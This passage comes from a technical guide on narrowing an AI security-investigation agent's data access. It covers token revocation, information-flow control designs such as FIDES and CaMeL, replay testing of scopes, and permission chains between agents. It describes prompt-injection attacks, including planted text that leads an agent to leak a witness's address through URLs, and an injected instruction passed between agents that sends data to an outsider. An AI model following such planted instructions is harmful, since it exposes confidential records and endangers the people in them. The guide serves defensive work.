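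The fifth step is necessary because some tokens contain everything a store needs to check them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a 2026 proposal, calls revoking such tokens "extremely hard or even impossible". It describes two remedies. The store can check each token's validity with a central service, which adds a network request to every read. Alternatively, tokens can expire after about five minutes, and a revoked agent is refused a new one.

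When someone disables a broad account, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, long enough to read 18,000 documents at 10 per second. A five-minute token allows at most 3,000. Neither lifetime is short enough to protect a single case, which takes 15 seconds to read.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already read, so the organization has to use the log to list the records the agent opened, replace any passwords or keys in them, and warn people whose safety depends on secrecy. It also has to isolate the planted text before a replacement agent reads it. Surapani and colleagues recommend suspending an agent's identity before retiring it, and never treating revocation as deletion, so that the audit records stay intact. Microsoft advises teams to practice disabling an agent and rotating its credentials. Timing the drill would also show how long an intruder could keep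 reading after the alarm.

### Ways out for a read-only agent

Even a read-only agent can often send data out. If it can fetch web pages, an attacker can plant text instructing it to fetch a URL on the attacker's server that contains a witness's address. If the agent's summary includes an image with that URL, the analyst's browser may make the same request when the analyst opens the summary.

An investigation agent should write only to its case file, and analysts should see its reports as plain text. The agent may still need to ask an outside service whether a link is malicious. A separate program can make those requests, using a short list of approved services and accepting only links that the mail system extracted before the agent began. Those links can't contain anything the agent read, because they existed before it opened any records.

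### How FIDES and CaMeL control where data goes

Some agents do have to send messages. Information-flow control labels data to control where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Before the agent acts, ordinary code allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice, and allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

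An agent that read a phishing email directly could do very little under the first rule. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and answer a question such as whether it asks for a password. If the answer can only be yes or no, it cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old, though without the yes-or-no restriction. The unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks, and no attack succeeded once the rules were on. This is how many tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking:

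| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the losses are deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Other losses came from the model confusing variable names, and a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

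In CaMeL, a stricter design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted data arrives. A second model without tools processes the untrusted text, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call. An email can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that the original CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. They also note that secrets can still leak through timing or through the number of times a program repeats a visible action.

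Later tests by others found that CaMeL reduced task completion more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. That paper promotes a competing design and had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so the comparison may be unfavorable to CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models with only its protection of the plan switched on and no rules about where data may go. On a set of industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Even without CaMeL, the attacks worked only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, so those two models had little to gain. The test used a fixed set of attacks, however,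 and a persistent attacker would adapt.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap that matters for systems like CLUE, in which one model directs others. They had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A planted line in the database got into the coordinator's instructions to the messaging agent, which treated them as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in their tests, but lowered performance on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

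*AgentDyn* (2026) reports the most discouraging result for investigations. The benchmark has 60 tasks that, like an investigation, require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of the tasks, although three of them completed more than half without protection.

A newer design, GAAP, plans in stages. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that GAAP did about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn's tasks, assuming the user approved every disclosure. GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run and took 6.7 times as long, which would make a four-minute investigation last nearly half an hour. In a separate test, it asked the user 1.5 questions per task, which would mean 54 a day for the invented organization. Removing the questions isn't a solution either,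 because the agent would probably complete fewer tasks. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's command line, completed 88.2% of office-type tasks when someone could approve exceptions and 58.8% when it blocked them.

Labels also tend to spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents in which anything that touches sensitive data becomes sensitive too. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. An investigation agent, which reads both confidential records and text written by strangers, would get the strictest label almost immediately.

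For most investigation agents, applying the labels only where data leaves the system is simpler. The agent can read the records in its case in any order and change its plan as it goes, but it has no tool for sending anything out. If people who received a phishing email need a warning, a separate program sends a fixed text to the recipients listed by the mail system. The agent decides only whether to request the warning, so a hijacked agent could cause a false alarm but couldn't put a witness's address in the message.

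## Testing the narrower account and retiring the broad one

An organization that already runs its agent on a broad account can't safely switch to per-case grants overnight, because nobody knows exactly which reads its investigations depend on. It can find out in stages while the broad account keeps working. But as long as the old credential works, an intruder who steals it can read all 3 million of the invented organization's documents, however narrow the new account is. The work goes in this order:

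1. List every credential the agent can reach, including tokens for connected services, keys in files on its host, and accounts it shares with other programs.
2. Mine the access logs to learn what past investigations read.
3. Draft a scope for each type of case, and have an investigator who handles such cases review it.
4. Run the scopes in record-only mode, in which the broker logs the reads it would have refused but lets them through.
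5. Test the narrow account on closed cases and against planted attacks.
6. Enforce the scopes one data source at a time.
7. Disable the old account, watch for anything that still tries to use it, and delete it.

If the first step misses a key to the log store, the agent can use that key to bypass every later limit. Searching the host and each data store's login records is more reliable than asking the team what the agent uses.

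### What access logs get wrong

Some cloud providers can draft a policy from an account's past activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that covers up to 90 days of logs. The tool doesn't identify individual reads of stored data, such as files in a case folder, which matter most for an investigation agent. It also counts denied requests, so the draft could include access the agent should never have. The agent's own case log is a better source because it ties each read to a case and can be compared with the evidence behind the verdict.

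Even a complete log can mislead, because it includes unnecessary reads and may contain no example of a rare investigation. If a type of case arises at random four times a year on average, there is a 37% chance that 90 days of logs contain none. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which presents a way to build log-mining tools, leaves such gaps for an administrator to fill.

In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these errors. They recorded which tools agents called on simulated tasks when every tool was available, then derived roles from those records using a standard method. Agents limited to those roles completed 64.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with full access. The roles omitted tools that agents needed but rarely called, and kept risky ones that agents called often.

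The researchers' own method is to remove a tool and run the task again. One task required an agent to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The agent used a command-line terminal in 31% of runs, so a method based on frequency would have kept the terminal. When the researchers removed it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and still finished. When they removed its permission to read those copies, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Roles built this way had fewer than half as many tools as log-based roles, yet agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The experiments removed tools and not records, but an organization can test a data source in the same way.

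### Record-only mode

Before trying a draft scope on live cases, the organization can check it against past reads. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that evaluates the last 90 days of access attempts under the current and proposed policies and lists the differences. The tool fails with more than 5,000 log entries, which an agent as busy as CLUE would produce in under two weeks. It also doesn't fully account for the narrowed temporary credentials that an access broker issues.

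Uber built its own simulator after an accidental permission change prevented Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders. The simulator evaluates past requests under both the current and proposed rules, because the logged outcome reflects whatever rules applied at the time. It doesn't yet support rules that depend on attributes looked up during the request. A per-case grant depends on several such attributes, including whether the case is still open, so the broker may have to compare the two sets of rules itself while cases are running.

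Google Cloud offers a record-only mode for customers' boundaries around their cloud services. Its *Dry run mode for service perimeters* explains that the mode logs only requests that the current policy allows and the draft would deny, so reviewers see just the effect of the change. Google Cloud's *Best practices for enabling VPC Service Controls* suggests running through every use of the system during the trial. At the invented organization, a four-week trial would cover about 1,000 cases, but the team would still have to stage the rare cases.

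Record-only mode shows how many reads a scope would block, but not how blocking them would affect the investigation. The agent might have found the same evidence elsewhere, or an early refusal might have led it to pursue a wrong lead.

### Replaying closed investigations

The organization can run the agent again on closed cases with the narrow account and check its verdicts. The data stores should show what they contained when the alert fired. The tester has to hide the original transcript and closing notes, or the agent may find the answer there. When the agent asks for wider access, the tester applies the written rules. The test agent should not be able to close real alerts or send messages.

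The tester also has to run the same cases with the broad account, because an agent that chooses its own steps, as CLUE does, may investigate the same alert differently each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 for the details the agents entered, such as search terms. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a tester should compare verdicts and findings rather than wording.

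Yagubyan found that differences in the details didn't predict failure. They could matter more under a narrow scope, where one search term may fall inside the grant and another outside it. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that ranking models by a single run gave the wrong order 29.3% of the time. It would therefore be safer to run each case three times with both accounts. For 200 cases, that is 1,200 runs, or 80 hours at four minutes each, and many can run in parallel.

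Suppose the tester takes the majority verdict for each case and account, and an investigator decides which verdicts are correct:

| | Narrow account correct | Narrow account wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad account correct | 176 | 12 |
| Broad account wrong | 4 | 8 |

With the narrow account, the agent got 20 cases wrong. With the broad account, it got eight of the same cases wrong and four others. Without the second set of runs, the tester might have blamed the narrow scope for all 20 errors. The agent got 16 cases right with only one of the accounts, 12 with the broad one and four with the narrow one. If the scope made no difference, those cases should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026)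 used to compare agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts.

An 8% chance is too high to conclude that the scope did harm, but low enough that the tester should examine the 12 cases individually. For each, the tester gives the agent access to the records that the scope withheld and runs the case several more times. If the agent then reliably reaches the correct verdict, the scope caused the failure.

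The tester needs a list of everything the scope withheld, including search results that the filter removed without the agent's knowledge. In a study by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent dismissed 98.6% of real attacks when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The attacks for which searches returned nothing may have been harder to investigate, and the model, GPT-4.1, is now old. But a scope that silently removes results could also lead an agent to dismiss real attacks.

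### What 200 successful replays can prove

After correcting the scope, the organization should test it on cases that played no part in the correction. Suppose it replays 200 new ones and the scope causes no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 200 replays without a failure is (1 − p)^200. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is:

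(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%. At 36 cases a day, a 1.5% rate would spoil an investigation roughly every two days. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit, so ruling out rates above 0.5% takes about 600 cases. Running the same 200 cases three times doesn't count as 600, because the repeats add no new kinds of case. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles future work.

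The result is much weaker for real attacks. Most alerts are false, so most of the cases can't show whether the narrow account would miss an attack. If only ten of the 200 cases were real attacks, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of attack investigations that the narrow scope could spoil. The organization should therefore sample real attacks separately, and add simulated attacks if it has too few.

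*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for staged cases. Its benchmark has 51 scenarios with known answers, some of them made by carrying out published attack techniques on test computers. Fifteen contain only harmless activity, and these are essential for revealing false alarms. In one part of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks, which would have been a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks, but it also flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log.

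### Measures to report together

An organization can improve almost any single measure by making another worse. Tsegai and colleagues designed a system that needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict. It missed 3.1% of attacks, while the best of the five ordinary designs missed 40.4%. But it sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others, so an organization that looked only at analysts' workload would have chosen a design that missed far more attacks.

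The organization should report five measures for both the narrow and broad accounts:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Documents that an intruder could read through a hijacked session, the agent's host or a stolen credential | The agent can't read enough to do its job |
| False denials | Share of cases in which a refusal blocked a read the investigation needed | The agent has stopped asking |
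| Missed findings | Share of real attacks or leaks that the agent dismissed | The agent flags nearly everything |
| Delay | Time from alert to verdict, for the median case and the slowest tenth | The agent gives up early |
| Human approvals | Access decisions per case that go to a person | The broker opens too much by rule |

The slowest tenth of cases matters because approvals affect only some cases. If one case in ten waits four hours for an answer, the median may hardly move. Before the test, the organization should write down how many more failures and how much more delay it would accept in exchange for the reduction in exposure, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.

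### Planted instructions and a revocation drill

The tester also needs to know whether the limits hold against an attacker, which ordinary cases don't show. The tester can put a harmless instruction to look up a decoy case somewhere an outsider could write, such as the user name in a failed login. The tester can then check the logs to see whether the agent made the request, whether the broker refused it, and whether anyone received an alert. The tester should try several wordings, including cover stories like those Canale's attacker used, and remove the text afterwards so that no later session follows it.

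If the model ignores the instruction, the broker goes untested, so the tester should also send the forbidden request directly, using the agent's credential. That request has to fail even if the model would never have made it.

In the revocation drill, a test session reads harmless documents continuously while staff respond to a simulated alarm by cutting off the agent's access. The time between the alarm and the last successful read supplies part of T in the exposure formula, and it may be longer than expected. According to Google Cloud's *Manage dry run configurations*, changes to its service boundaries can take up to 30 minutes to take effect. The drill should include at least one token obtained through token exchange, since such a token may keep working after the account is disabled.

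### Permissions that combine across agents

A set of agents can be dangerous even if each one passes these tests. Suppose the invented organization has a phishing agent that reads strangers' emails and writes case notes. A leak agent reads those notes along with HR files and writes reports, and a third agent emails the reports to outside lawyers. Each agent has only the access its job requires. But instructions in a phishing email could get into the notes, influence which HR files the leak agent opens, and change where the third agent sends the report.

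In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find such chains. The reviewer lists what each agent can read and write, then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads. Two agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because even a reply can carry planted instructions. The reviewer keeps only the arrows that connect parts of the organization distant or sensitive enough to meet a threshold set by the security team. Following the arrows from an agent shows what it might be able to do through others.

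Some chains connect areas that are supposed to stay separate, such as phishing reports and HR files. Others connect an agent requesting access with one that can approve it. In Parisel's worked example, an agent writes evidence into a queue, and a second agent reads the queue before deciding whether to release a file to the first. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it can influence the decision. An organization would create the same problem if it let an AI model approve wider access based on the requesting agent's notes.

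Parisel's method is deliberately cautious, so it will flag some chains that no attacker could use. The paper applies it only to an invented company, so there is no evidence yet of how many false warnings it would produce in a real one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes SEAgent, which enforces rules over a similar map while agents run. SEAgent blocked an attack that used one agent as a confused deputy for another. In the invented company, the simplest remedy is to let the phishing agent pass on record numbers and other fixed fields, but no free text, and to give the third agent a fixed list of recipients.

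### Switching over

The organization should enforce the scopes on one data source at a time, so that if verdicts get worse, the team knows which source to check first. Payroll data and informants' files are good sources to start with because they are sensitive and few investigations need them. Sign-in logs and email can follow once the broker has proved reliable. If the limit on one source causes too many failures, the team can return that source to record-only mode until a set date, while the others stay restricted.

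Before disabling the broad account, the organization should save the results of its broad replays, since it won't be able to repeat them. It should then leave the account disabled long enough for infrequent jobs to run, perhaps three months. Any attempted login then comes from either a forgotten program or a person with a stolen credential. After this period, the team can delete the account and remove its keys from configuration files and backups. Keeping a working copy for emergencies would preserve the exposure that the migration was meant to remove.

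AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter to find access that nobody uses. The organization should also repeat the narrow replays whenever it changes the model, because a new model may look for evidence in different places. Between reviews, these symptoms can reveal a problem:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Investigators use emergency access every day | The normal grant omits records that a common type of case needs |
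| Verdicts of "insufficient evidence" are rising | The scope is too narrow, or a log has changed its field names and the broker's filter no longer matches them |
| More searches return nothing, and more alerts close as false alarms | A filter is removing evidence without telling the agent |
| Grants never expire | The broker renews them whenever the agent asks, or nobody closes finished cases |
| Approvers accept nearly every request within seconds | Too many routine requests go to people |
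| The broker never refuses anything | The scope is still too broad, or the agent has another route to the data |
| A data store logs reads without a case number | The agent still holds a credential that bypasses the broker |
| Permissions grow every month and never shrink | Staff respond to access errors by adding permissions, and nobody reviews them |
| Two agents' names appear on reads with the same credential | The agents share an account, so each has the other's access |
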